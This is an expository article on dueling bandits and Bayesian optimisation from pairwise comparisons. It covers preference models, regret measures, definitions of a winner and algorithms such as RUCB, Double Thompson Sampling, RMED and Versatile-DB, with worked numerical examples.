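# Dueling bandits and bias-robust Bayesian optimisation from pairwise human comparisons

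## What is a dueling bandit, and what can a learner find out from comparisons?

A dueling bandit is a learning problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options from a set, shows both, and finds out only how they compare, not how good either one is. The options may be ranking rules for a search engine, candidate drugs or alternative answers from a language model. The learner has to work out from the comparisons which option is best, and in most versions of the problem it is also penalised for every poor option it shows.

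The name "dueling bandit" adapts that of the multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after a casino machine with arms to pull. In the multi-armed bandit problem, the learner tries one option per round and receives a noisy numerical reward. Suppose one arm has given an average reward of 0.6 over fifty pulls and another 0.5 over two pulls. Pulling the first arm again is the safe choice (exploitation). But two pulls are little evidence, so the second arm may well be better, and the learner can only find out by pulling it more (exploration). A learner that never explores can stay stuck on a mediocre arm forever, but if it never stops exploring, it keeps pulling arms it already knows are bad.

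The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret, which is the total reward the best option would have brought in minus the total the learner collected. Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues set out this measure in their survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2021). Some regret is unavoidable because the learner starts without information about which option is best. The goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

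A standard bandit algorithm needs a numerical reward after every pull, but search engines had no reliable one. Yue and Joachims (2009) started from this problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. A company choosing between two ranking rules can pay judges to grade documents, but grading is expensive and ignores who is searching. It can count clicks for free instead, but users tend to click whatever is near the top of the page, relevant or not, so a click count is a poor score.

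Clicks work better as votes between two rankings than as scores for one. The engine runs both ranking rules on the same query, shows the user a merged list and records which rule supplied the results they clicked. Both rules have results near the top, so position gives neither much of an advantage. Earlier experiments by Radlinski and colleagues had shown that this technique, called interleaving, reliably indicates which of two rankings users prefer, although there was still no reliable way to convert clicks into a score, such as 5.6, for a single ranking. Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues later brought together the scattered studies of interleaving in *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (2012). Whether people in general compare more reliably than they score is a separate empirical question.

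Yue and Joachims let the ranking rules vary continuously, representing each rule as a vector of weights. In the same year, *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, studied a finite list of rules, and a journal version followed in 2012. Their standard example is a firm that installs search software on a new customer's intranet. The software comes with K ready-made ranking rules, one of which suits this customer's documents best, and every query sent to another rule returns worse results than necessary. They also mention the taste of food and the attractiveness of products, where absolute ratings have no natural scale but people can easily say "A tastes better than B".

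### The rules of a duel

In each round, or duel, the learner picks two options x₁ and x₂, possibly the same one twice, and observes which wins. The outcomes depend on a preference matrix P, whose entry P(i, j) is the probability that option i beats option j. For a large population of users, P(i, j) is the share who prefer i to j. P(i, j) and P(j, i) add up to one, so P(i, i) is one half. In the basic model, the matrix is fixed and the duels are independent, so repeating a duel is like tossing the same biased coin again.

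A duel of this kind is binary, meaning that its outcome is only which option won. *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (Kirschner and Krause, 2021) uses a quantitative duel, whose outcome is a noisy estimate of how much better the first option is than the second. The two kinds of outcome carry different amounts of information and usually come from evaluators doing different tasks.

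A learner can estimate the probability that one option beats another from the share of duels it wins. After n duels, Yue and colleagues put an interval of half-width √(ln(1/δ)/n) around that share, where δ is the tolerated error probability, and declare a winner once the interval no longer contains one half. The number of duels needed is roughly ln(1/δ) divided by the square of the gap between the true win probability and one half. With δ = 0.05, it takes about 56 duels to declare a winner when one option wins 73% of the time, and about 1,200 when it wins 55% of the time. Near-ties need the most duels, though choosing the wrong option in a near-tie also does little harm.

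### Utilities and link functions

A list of a hundred options contains 4,950 pairs. If the preference matrix can be anything at all, a duel between two options carries no information about any other pair, and preferences may even run in a circle, in which case it is no longer obvious what "best" means. Most of the theory in this field therefore assumes more structure. Each option x has a hidden utility f(x), a single number, and the probability of winning depends only on the difference:

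P(x₁ beats x₂) = s(f(x₁) − f(x₂)).

The function s is the link function. Yue and Joachims require it to rise from 0 to 1, to satisfy s(−z) = 1 − s(z) so that the order of the two options doesn't matter, and to be steepest at zero. A small improvement in an option therefore changes its probability of winning most when the duel is close.

The most common choice is the logistic link, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives the Bradley–Terry–Luce model of paired comparisons. This model is usually written in terms of a positive strength m(i) for each option i, and option i beats option j with probability m(i)/(m(i) + m(j)). Setting m(i) = e^(f(i)) and dividing the numerator and denominator by m(i) turns this probability into s(f(i) − f(j)).

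The probit link instead assumes that the evaluator perceives each option's value with random error. Each perceived value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the option's true utility, and the option with the higher draw wins. The difference between two draws has variance 2, so x₁ beats x₂ with probability Φ((f(x₁) − f(x₂))/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

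If options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, then under the logistic link A beats B with probability 0.731 and C with probability 0.881. Under the probit link just described, the probabilities are 0.760 and 0.921. The two curves have much the same shape, and it would take a lot of data to tell which one a given group of people follows.

Assuming a utility lets the learner predict comparisons between pairs it has never tried. Under the logistic link, the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2.72 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, then A must beat C at 7.39 to 1, which is the probability of 0.881 given above. A hundred options need only 99 numbers instead of 4,950, and preferences cannot form a cycle. However, the evaluator's choices may not fit this assumption.

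### Dueling regret

Since the learner shows two options per round, a fair measure of its losses has to charge for both. Let x⋆ be the best option. The regret of one round is

[P(x⋆ beats x₁) + P(x⋆ beats x₂) − 1] / 2,

and the dueling regret is the sum of these charges over all rounds. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, use exactly this form. The two 2009 papers leave out the division by two, so their figures are twice as large for the same behaviour.

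In the example, a learner that shows B and C incurs a regret of (0.731 + 0.881 − 1)/2 = 0.306. The table lists this regret for every pair, alongside the shortfall in utility, which is f(x⋆) minus the average utility of the two options shown.

| Pair shown | Dueling regret | Utility shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.116 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.190 | 1 |
| B and B | 0.231 | 1 |
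| B and C | 0.306 | 1.5 |
| C and C | 0.381 | 2 |

Only a duel between A, the best option, and itself incurs no regret. A learner in this framework commits to its answer by choosing such a duel, but the result is a coin toss and gives no information. To learn anything about A, the learner has to compare it with a worse option and incur regret. Some work uses a more lenient measure, weak regret, which counts only the better option of the two, so a duel between A and C incurs none. This measure suits a setting where the user takes the better of two offers and ignores the other.

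Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, in *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (2024), point out that dueling regret and utility shortfall are equivalent up to constant factors. In the table, their ratio stays between 0.19 and 0.23. The constants depend on how flat the link becomes over the range of utilities. If C were 10 units worse than A instead of 2, showing C twice would produce a utility shortfall of 10 but still add just under 0.5 to dueling regret, because the probability of losing a duel cannot exceed 1.

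The learner never observes its regret from a duel. It sees only which option won, but its regret depends on how both options would have fared against the best option, which it has not yet identified. An ordinary bandit learner, by contrast, sees the reward it earns, apart from noise. Yue and colleagues therefore class dueling bandits under partial monitoring, the family of problems in which the feedback differs from the loss.

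### What comparisons leave open

If we add 100 to every utility, the utilities of A, B and C become 102, 101 and 100. The differences between them stay the same, and so do the win probabilities. An algorithm therefore can't distinguish the two sets of utilities, however many duels it runs, so it can learn f only up to an additive constant.

The learner can still find the best option, because adding a constant to f does not move its maximum. Kirschner and Krause use the same observation in a setting where the evaluator gives scores and an unknown bias, independent of the option, shifts each score. The learner cannot distinguish a constant added to f from part of the bias, so it can at best recover differences in f between options, which are enough to find the maximum.

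The constant does matter for some other questions. A learner can be certain that A is the best of the three without knowing whether A is any good. If launching nothing is a possible decision, it has to be one of the options in the duels. Pásztor and colleagues analyse a warm-up case in which one side of every duel is a fixed option of known utility zero, which reduces the problem to an ordinary bandit with yes-or-no rewards.

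By contrast, a learner that knows the link can determine the scale of f, and so the sizes of the differences in utility. Doubling the utilities to 4, 2 and 0 raises A's probability of beating B from 0.731 to 0.881, which the learner can detect. But the inferred sizes are only as accurate as the assumed link. If the link is unknown, steeper preferences and a steeper link produce the same data, so the learner can recover only the order of the options.

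### Searching a continuous space

When the options form a continuum, the learner cannot try them all. Yue and Joachims proposed Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, which needs only wins and losses. It keeps a current option, picks a new point a step away in a random direction, and duels the two. If the new point wins, the current option moves a little way in that direction. Otherwise it stays where it is. Points uphill win more often than points downhill, so on average the moves follow the slope upward.

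They proved that the regret after T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4). The bound on average regret therefore falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many duels. In simulations on a 50-dimensional ball, their method received only the outcome of one random duel after each step, while a rival method received the exact win probability. The two performed very similarly, which is encouraging for one-bit feedback.

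The proof requires f to be strictly concave, so it has only one peak, but many design problems have several. Bayesian optimisation drops this requirement and assumes instead that similar options have similar utilities. The standard theory, from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009), covers a learner that sees noisy values of f directly. The paper's running example is finding the hottest spot in a building full of temperature sensors. Nearby sensors give similar readings, and each reading drains a battery, so the aim is to switch on as few sensors as possible.

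A kernel k(x, x′) expresses how similar two options are. The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−r²/2l²), depends only on the distance r between them. It equals 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at distance l, and practically nothing at 3l. The Matérn kernels, another common family, have a parameter ν for smoothness and allow rougher functions. The learner then treats the values of f as jointly normal random variables with the kernel as their covariance, a model known as a Gaussian process. After t observations y with noise variance τ, the predicted mean and the uncertainty at any option x are

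μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ(K + τI)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ(K + τI)⁻¹c(x),

where K holds the similarities among the options tried so far and c(x) the similarities between those options and x. A single observation shows what the formulas do. Let y = 1 and τ = 0.25. At the point of measurement the predicted mean is 0.8 and the variance has dropped from 1 to 0.2. At distance l the mean is 0.49 and the variance 0.71. At distance 3l the learner knows essentially what it knew before.

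The next choice has to balance the predicted value μ(x) against the uncertainty σ(x). Always sampling where σ(x) is largest ignores the observed values, so it maps the whole function and wastes effort on regions that are clearly poor. Always sampling where μ(x) is largest tends to get stuck on a minor peak. GP-UCB, the rule that Srinivas and colleagues analyse, picks the option with the largest μ(x) + √β·σ(x), where β sets the weight on uncertainty. It can therefore pick an option because its predicted value is high or because that value is uncertain.

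### The size of f and the information gain

Guarantees for such methods need some assumption about f. One can assume either that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, or that f is fixed and has bounded norm, ‖f‖ ≤ B. Kirschner and Krause make the second assumption, as do Pásztor and colleagues. The norm measures the size and roughness of f together, relative to the kernel. For a weighted sum of kernel functions, f(x) = Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, x), the squared norm is Σ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

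What the bound buys is a limit on differences. For any two options,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B·√(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

Under the squared-exponential kernel, two options a tenth of l apart can differ in utility by at most 0.1B, and two options a full l apart by at most 0.89B. Given B and the kernel, a learner can therefore use data at one point to bound the utility at other points. In applications, B and the right kernel have to be guessed, and the guarantees are only as reliable as those guesses.

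The remaining quantity is the information gain, which measures how much a set of observations reduces uncertainty about f. For observations at a set of points with similarity matrix K, it equals ½ ln det(I + K/τ). With τ = 0.25 again, one observation gives a gain of 0.80. Two observations give 1.61 if their points are unrelated, 1.48 if the points are a distance l apart, and 1.10 if they are the same point. The second observation adds less the more similar its point is to the first. The maximum gain over all choices of T points, written γ_T, is the most that can be learned about f in T rounds. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) describe it in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* as a measure of how difficult the optimisation is.

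Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of GP-UCB grows no faster than √(γ_T·T) if f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and no faster than γ_T·√T if f is only assumed to have bounded norm. For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ_T grows like (log T)^(d+1), so both bounds stay close to √T.

Matérn kernels are harder, and the second guarantee, which has the form γ_T·√T, is useful for them only if the bound on γ_T is tight enough. In two dimensions with ν = 2.5, the original estimate by Srinivas and colleagues lets γ_T grow like T^0.55. The guarantee then grows faster than T, which makes it weaker than the trivial bound that regret grows at most linearly with the number of rounds. Vakili and colleagues reduced the exponent of γ_T to d/(2ν + d), here 0.29, which improves the guarantee to T^0.79. Their exponent matches the known lower bound, so it cannot be reduced further.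 For rough functions of many variables, where the dimension d exceeds 2ν, a guarantee of this form is still weaker than the trivial bound.

### Regret while learning, and the final choice

Regret adds up the losses along the way, but often only the option the learner recommends at the end matters. The two are related because the best of the first T options shown falls short of the optimum by at most the average regret, as Srinivas and colleagues note. The learner may not know which option was best, but picking one of the T at random gives an expected shortfall equal to the average regret. So if regret grows slowly, the learner can make a good final recommendation.

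A learner can find the best option efficiently and still run up a large regret, if it does so through duels between options that are all far from the best. Bengs and colleagues separate the two aims by how they count duels. When the aim is low regret, a duel adds more regret the worse its options are. When the aim is to name the best option, or one close to it, with a given confidence, every duel counts the same and the learner tries to use few of them.

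The right measure depends on who makes the comparisons. A search engine that experiments on live users harms them a little each time it shows a bad ranking, so regret is the natural measure. A firm that pays tasters by the hour to compare recipes loses nothing extra when a recipe is bad. It also has no use for a duel between the best recipe and itself, although that round is ideal for minimising regret.

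## How do dueling-bandit algorithms find the best of a short list?

If every option has a hidden utility, the best option is the one with the highest utility. It beats every other option in a duel and has the highest average win rate. Without hidden utilities, one option may beat all the others while another has the highest average win rate, or there may be no option that beats all the others. An algorithm for general preferences therefore needs a definition of "best".

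### Four definitions of the best option

Suppose 45% of a search engine's users prefer three ranking rules in the order A, B, C; 20% prefer them in the order B, C, A; and 35% prefer them in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B in 80% of duels, B beats C in 65%, and C beats A in 55%. The population's preferences form a cycle even though each user's ranking is consistent.

A Condorcet winner beats every other option, meaning that it wins more than half of its duels against each of them. This example has none. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options. Every preference matrix has at least one Copeland winner, but here each rule beats exactly one other, so all three tie.

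The Borda score of an option is its probability of beating another option drawn at random, and the Borda winner is the option with the highest score. A scores 0.625, C 0.45 and B 0.425, so A is the Borda winner, even though most users prefer C to A.

A von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options that wins at least half of its duels against each option. Such a lottery always exists, by a result in game theory. In the example, the lottery shows A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, and it wins exactly half of its duels against each rule. C gets the largest share because it beats A, the rule that does best on average.

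These definitions can give different answers even without a cycle. Each entry in the next matrix is the probability that the row's option beats the column's option.

| | A | B | C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B has by far the highest Borda score. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, argue for the Condorcet winner because users who have to choose between A and B prefer A, regardless of how the two fare against C. The Borda winner also depends on what else is on the list. If we remove C, A becomes the Borda winner by 0.51 to 0.49, although users' preferences between A and B haven't changed.

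However, A is the Condorcet winner by only two margins of one percentage point each. Showing B instead loses only 0.01 per round by the Condorcet standard, while showing A loses 0.23 per round by the Borda standard. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) constructs a similar matrix and concedes that the Borda winner may be more appropriate there.

Most algorithms for short lists look for a Condorcet winner, so it matters how often one exists. Zoghi and colleagues took 64 simple ranking rules from a standard search dataset and estimated all the win probabilities from simulated clicks. At every list size, a random subset of the rules had a Condorcet winner with probability above 97%. The probability that a subset had a consistent order fell rapidly as the list grew, because some of the rules formed cycles. An option outside a cycle can still beat every other option,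 so a list with cycles can have a Condorcet winner.

### Eliminating options one by one

The earliest algorithms assumed much more than a Condorcet winner. Write Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − ½ for the margin by which option i beats option j. Interleaved Filter, from the paper by Yue, Broder and colleagues that introduced the finite problem, needs three assumptions, which Bengs and colleagues set out:

- The options have a total order, in which a better option always beats a worse one.
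- Strong stochastic transitivity holds. If i is better than j and j is better than k, then Δ(i, k) is at least as large as both Δ(i, j) and Δ(j, k).
- The stochastic triangle inequality holds. For the same three options, Δ(i, k) is at most Δ(i, j) + Δ(j, k).

The logistic utility model satisfies all three. In the earlier example with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the margins between neighbours were both 0.231. The margin between the extremes was 0.381, which is larger than either of these but smaller than their sum, 0.462.

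Interleaved Filter starts with one option as the candidate and duels it against each remaining option in turn. It keeps a confidence interval for the candidate's probability of beating each one. Once an interval shows which of the two options is better, the algorithm drops the worse one. If the candidate is dropped, the option that beat it becomes the new candidate. The last option left is the answer, and the algorithm duels it against itself for all remaining rounds.

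Transitivity speeds up the search because a better candidate beats each weak option by at least as large a margin as its predecessor did, so the weak options drop out after fewer duels. The triangle inequality limits the loss from close duels. If two options nearly tie, their distances from the best option are similar, so neither adds much more loss per duel than the other, even in a long series.

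The expected regret grows no faster than K log T / Δmin, where K is the number of options, T the number of rounds and Δmin the best option's smallest margin over any other. Bounds of this form appear throughout the field. Detecting a margin Δ takes about log T / Δ² duels, and each duel involving an option with that margin adds about Δ to the regret, so eliminating the option adds about log T / Δ. The logarithm appears because the algorithm sets its error probability to 1/T. A wrong final choice could add regret proportional to T, but because this happens with probability 1/T, it adds only a constant to the expected regret.

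Beat the Mean, by Yue and Joachims (2011), compares each option with an average opponent instead of the candidate. In each round, it takes the remaining option with the fewest duels so far and pairs it with a random remaining option. Each option's score is its share of wins, regardless of opponent. The algorithm drops an option once its score is significantly below another's.

The method tolerates violations of strong transitivity, up to a factor γ. For the best option i and any two others with j better than k, γ·Δ(i, k) must be at least as large as both Δ(i, j) and Δ(j, k). When γ = 1, this condition is strong transitivity relative to the best option. The regret bound becomes γ⁷K log T / Δmin and holds with high probability.

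The seventh power makes this bound very loose. In the matrix above, A beats C by only 0.01 while B beats C by 0.49, so γ is 49 and γ⁷ is about 680 billion. That matrix is extreme, but an earlier version of the Relative Upper Confidence Bound paper, by Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), reports γ values of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3 for lists of 16, 32 and 64 ranking rules. Even the smallest of these gives a γ⁷ of about 63,000. The user also has to supply γ. If it is too low, the algorithm can settle on the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner, and if it is too high, the algorithm explores far longer than it needs to.

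Both elimination methods also need to know T in advance, since they use it to set their confidence levels. Guessing too high leads to unnecessary exploration, while a user who guesses too low reaches the end without an answer and has to start again.

### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB) needs a Condorcet winner, but it doesn't need an ordering of the other options, a value for γ or a fixed number of rounds. Like GP-UCB, it is optimistic, in that it treats each option as a possible winner until the duels rule that out.

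For each ordered pair, RUCB computes an upper bound on the probability that i beats j,

u(i, j) = wins of i over j / n + √(α ln t / n),

where n is the number of duels between the two options, t is the current round and α is a constant above ½. Suppose the learner has run 200 duels between three options, so t = 201, and take α = 0.51, the value from the experiments by Zoghi and colleagues.

| Pair | Duels | Wins | Added bonus | Upper bounds |
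|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | A 60, B 40 | 0.16 | A over B 0.76, B over A 0.56 |
| A and C | 40 | A 32, C 8 | 0.26 | A over C 1.06, C over A 0.46 |
| B and C | 60 | B 39, C 21 | 0.21 | B over C 0.86, C over B 0.56 |

The algorithm first lists the options that could still be the Condorcet winner, which are those whose upper bounds are all at least 0.5. A and B qualify, but C does not because its upper bound against A is only 0.46.

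RUCB then picks one of the qualifying options at random as the champion. Suppose it picks A. The challenger is the option with the highest upper bound against the champion. Against A, B's upper bound is 0.56 and C's is 0.46, while A itself counts as exactly 0.5, so B becomes the challenger. A and B duel, and the algorithm updates their record. If RUCB had picked B as champion, A would have been the challenger, with an upper bound of 0.76, and the same two options would have dueled.

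If A keeps winning 60% of these duels, B's upper bound against A falls below 0.5 after about 200 more. A is then the only possible champion, and the highest upper bound against A is A's own 0.5, so the algorithm duels A against itself, which adds no regret. Because the bonus contains ln t, the other options' upper bounds rise slowly while A duels itself. Occasionally one of them passes 0.5, and RUCB tests that option again.

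Zoghi and colleagues proved a regret bound of order K log T for RUCB, rather than K² log T, although a matrix of K options contains about K²/2 unknown probabilities. They did this by changing how the algorithm draws the champion. Once a single option remains on the list of possible winners, RUCB records it as the presumed best and draws it as champion at least half the time, until a duel result contradicts the presumption. Each of the other options then drops out through duels with the presumed best, which involve only K − 1 pairs.

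In simulations with up to 64 ranking rules and 4.5 million rounds, RUCB accumulated less than half the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, an elimination method that duels random pairs. RUCB's worst run was considerably better than Condorcet SAVAGE's best. Beat the Mean's regret was still growing linearly when the simulations ended.

The guarantee is weak when the margins are small. Its bound contains 1/Δ² where the bound for Interleaved Filter contains 1/Δ, so with a margin of 0.01 it is larger by a factor of up to 100.

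### Double Thompson Sampling

RUCB keeps testing B as long as B could be better than A. Thompson sampling, an idea from 1933, tests an option about as often as it is likely to be better. To do this, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, draws one random sample from it and acts as if the sample were true.

Wu and Liu apply this idea to both sides of the duel. Their Double Thompson Sampling describes each win probability by a beta distribution, whose parameters are the two options' wins against each other plus one. A round has four steps:

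1. Using the same upper bounds as RUCB, count how many others each option could beat, and keep only the options with the highest count.
2. Draw a full preference matrix from the beta distributions. The first option is the one, among those kept, that beats the most others in this sample.
3. Draw fresh samples of every other option's probability of beating the first option. The first option itself counts as 0.5.
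4. Leave out options that almost certainly beat the first one, since a duel with them would reveal little. The second option is the one with the highest sampled probability among the rest.

At the point shown in the table above, B is better than A in only about 2% of samples, and C almost never is. So the algorithm picks A as the first option in about 98% of rounds, and picks A again as the second in about 98% of those. It already duels A against itself about 95% of the time, while RUCB would spend the next 200 rounds on duels between A and B.

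Sampling alone can nearly always favour the wrong option. Wu and Liu describe a list where one option beats every other with probability 0.501, while a rival loses narrowly to that option but beats all the rest with certainty. In a random sample, the true winner beats each opponent about half the time, so on a long list the rival nearly always has more wins. The upper bounds in step 1 remove the rival once enough duels have shown that it loses to the winner, but telling 0.501 from 0.5 with 95% confidence takes about a million duels.

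Double Thompson Sampling finds a Copeland winner for any matrix without exact ties, even when there is no Condorcet winner, with regret of order K² log T. Wu and Liu tighten this to K log T + K² log log T when a Condorcet winner exists, and in most practical cases when one does not. The second term grows extremely slowly with T, but after a million rounds with 64 options it is still about 12 times the first, ignoring constants.

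These bounds also measure regret differently, by comparing Copeland scores. An option's Copeland score is the share of other options it beats. In the matrix with margins of 0.01, A beats both others and B beats one, so showing B twice gives a Copeland regret of 0.5 but a dueling regret of 0.01. The Copeland measure ignores how narrowly an option loses, so it is a harsh standard when near-ties are harmless.

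### The lower bound and RMED

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, worked out how small regret can possibly be when a Condorcet winner exists. To rule out an option i, the learner has to establish that something beats it. If j beats i, and i wins their duels with probability p, this takes at least about log T / d(p) duels, where

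d(p) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

measures how easy it is to tell a coin with bias p from a fair one. For small margins, d is close to 2Δ². Each duel between i and j costs the average of their two margins against the winner. The lowest possible regret is therefore the sum, over all losing options, of the cost of ruling each one out with its cheapest opponent.

An algorithm can sometimes rule out a losing option with less regret by dueling it against another loser instead of the winner. In one of the paper's examples, the winner beats each of three other options 60% of the time, and those three beat one another in a cycle 90% of the time. Ruling out a loser by dueling it against the winner adds about 2.5 log T to the regret, while using the loser that usually beats it adds only about 0.27 log T. Each duel between two losers adds twice as much regret because both options are bad, but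 the algorithm needs only about one eighteenth as many duels.

The same lower bound holds even if the learner knows that the options have a total order, so the stronger assumption of the elimination methods does not lower the attainable regret in the long run.

Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence, or RMED, is an algorithm based on the lower bound. For each option i, it adds up n·d(p) over all the opponents that have won at least half of their duels with i, where p is now the observed share of i's wins. It treats e^(−I), where I is this total, as the likelihood that i is the Condorcet winner, so a larger total makes i a less plausible winner. In the 200-duel example, A has a total of 0, B has 2.0 and C has 10.5. An option remains a candidate while its total exceeds the smallest one by no more than log t plus a small allowance for the length of the list. Here log t is 5.3, so B remains a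 candidate and C does not.

The basic version, RMED1, takes the options in play in turn. It duels each against the current favourite if the favourite is ahead of it, and the favourite against itself. Its regret is of order K log T, and the constant also matches the lower bound whenever duelling the winner is the way to rule out each loser with the least regret. Komiyama and colleagues found that this condition nearly holds for real ranking rules. On a list of 16, the exceptions added less than 1.2% to the regret on average. In the example with the cycle, however, RMED1's regret would be about nine times the minimum. A second version, RMED2, estimates as it runs which opponent would rule out each option with the least regret.

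"Optimal" here refers to the limit of very many rounds. RMED begins by comparing every pair, and Saha and Gaillard point out that its bound has large constant terms that grow with K² and 1/Δmin². In a short experiment, those terms can matter more than the logarithmic term.

### Two ordinary bandits playing each other

All these algorithms needed new designs and new proofs. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, asked whether an ordinary bandit algorithm could do the work instead. They assumed utilities between 0 and 1 and a linear link,

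P(x₁ beats x₂) = (1 + f(x₁) − f(x₂)) / 2.

Suppose the left side of the duel always draws its option from the same distribution. An option x on the right then wins with probability ½ + f(x)/2, minus an amount that is the same for every x. An ordinary bandit algorithm can treat a win as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0, and it will find the option with the highest utility. But the left side also has to improve, or it will add regret forever.

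Doubler divides the rounds into periods, each twice as long as the one before. Within a period, a bandit algorithm chooses the right option, and the left option is drawn at random from everything the right side chose in the previous period. The pool of opponents therefore stays the same within each period and improves from one period to the next. This method increases the regret by a factor of log T.

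MultiSBM keeps a separate bandit algorithm for every option. When option i is on the left, its algorithm chooses the right-hand option j and receives the result. In the next round, j moves to the left and its algorithm chooses. Each algorithm therefore always compares options against the same opponent. Bengs and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, MultiSBM's regret is asymptotically the same as that of the underlying bandit algorithm on an ordinary bandit problem. Komiyama and colleagues give the rate as K log T.

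Sparring is the simplest of the three. One bandit algorithm chooses the left option, another chooses the right, and each receives a reward when its option wins. Agrawal and Chaporkar (2019), in *KLUCB Approach to Copeland Bandits*, call this a symmetric method. RUCB is asymmetric because it picks one option as champion and the other to challenge it.

Sparring did well in simulations, but it is harder to analyse because each side's opponent is also learning. An option that wins 70% of its duels early on will win fewer later because the opponent has improved. But algorithms such as UCB assume that an option's average reward stays constant.

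Saha and Gaillard showed that this problem disappears if each side uses an algorithm that makes no assumption about how rewards arise. Their argument is short. Give a side a loss of 1 when its option loses the duel, so that the two losses always add up to 1. Now suppose each side had instead shown some option k against the opponent's actual choice. The two expected losses would have added up to 2 − P(k beats x₁) − P(k beats x₂). The difference between the two sums is

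P(k beats x₁) + P(k beats x₂) − 1,

which is exactly twice the dueling regret against k. The expected dueling regret is therefore the average of the two sides' ordinary regrets. The argument uses no utility, no ordering and no link, and it still works if the preference matrix changes in every round.

Their algorithm, Versatile-DB, has each side of the duel run a bandit method by Zimmert and Seldin. This method performs well whether rewards are random or follow an arbitrary ("adversarial") sequence. Each side estimates every option's total loss and chooses options with low totals more often. After a duel, it divides the chosen option's loss by the probability of choosing that option and adds the result to the option's total. If it chose an option with probability 0.1 and lost, it adds 1/0.1 = 10. This correction makes up for the rounds in which the side did not choose the option, so the estimates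 are right on average.

With K options and T rounds, one algorithm has expected regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1 against the best fixed option, even if the preference matrix changes arbitrarily between rounds. If the matrix is fixed and has a Condorcet winner, the same algorithm with the same settings has regret of order Σ log T / Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the winner's margin over option i. For ten options, a million rounds and a winner that beats every other option 60% of the time, the general bound is about 12,600 and the fixed-preference bound is about 6,100. A learner that never showed the winner would have a regret of 100,000.

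The bound for fixed preferences was the first for a general Condorcet winner that avoided both the 1/Δ² of RUCB and a K² factor in front of the logarithm. It limits the expected regret, so a single run can exceed it. In Saha and Gaillard's simulations with ten options, averaged over 20 runs, Versatile-DB generally had the lowest regret, though Double Thompson Sampling was close in some cases.

### The price of the Borda winner

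When preferences change, the Condorcet winner is hard to use as a target, because guaranteeing that one exists requires assuming that the same option beats all others in every round. That assumption rules out most kinds of change. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) therefore measures regret against the option with the highest total Borda score over all rounds, which always exists.

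Dueling-EXP3 draws both options independently from one probability distribution. After each duel, it estimates the left option's Borda score, dividing the duel's result by the probabilities of both draws, and shifts the distribution towards options with high estimated totals. A small share of the draws is always uniform, so every option keeps some chance of being drawn. With K options and T rounds, the regret is of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the average regret takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times at the √(KT) rate.

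No algorithm can do better than this, again apart from logarithmic factors. To prove it, Saha and colleagues divide the options into a good half and a bad half. Options within the same half tie, and good options beat bad ones with probability 0.9, except for one good option that beats them with probability 0.9 + ε. The good options have Borda scores near 0.7 and the bad ones near 0.3.

The learner loses little by dueling two good options, but these duels are all ties, so it learns nothing from them. It can identify the special option only through duels against bad options, each of which adds about 0.2 to its loss, and it needs on the order of K/ε² such duels. If it stops early and settles on an ordinary good option, it loses an amount proportional to ε in every round, or εT in total. The hardest ε for the learner is (K/T)^(1/3), which makes the two losses equal at K^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

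The preference matrix in this proof never changes, so the higher rate comes from the Borda target, not from the changing preferences that Saha and colleagues set out to study. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) also describes the lower bound as one for stationary preferences. Versatile-DB achieves √(KT) even when preferences change, because its regret depends only on how the best option would have done against the options the learner showed. A Borda score depends on results against every option, including bad ones that the learner would otherwise avoid showing.

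Finding the Borda winner of a fixed matrix is easy if only the final choice matters. The learner tests an option by dueling it against a random opponent and counting a win as a reward, so any ordinary bandit algorithm can choose which option to test next. Wu and colleagues explain that this method doesn't keep regret low because the random opponent is on average a mediocre option. Showing it adds a constant amount of regret in every round, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

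### Why a long list defeats these methods

Each of these guarantees for a general preference matrix grows with K, and the lower bounds show that this is unavoidable because every option needs duels of its own. This is manageable with 64 ranking rules, where RMED's opening round of all pairs takes 2,016 duels. A recipe with six ingredients and ten possible amounts of each has a million options, and the opening round alone would take about 500 billion duels.

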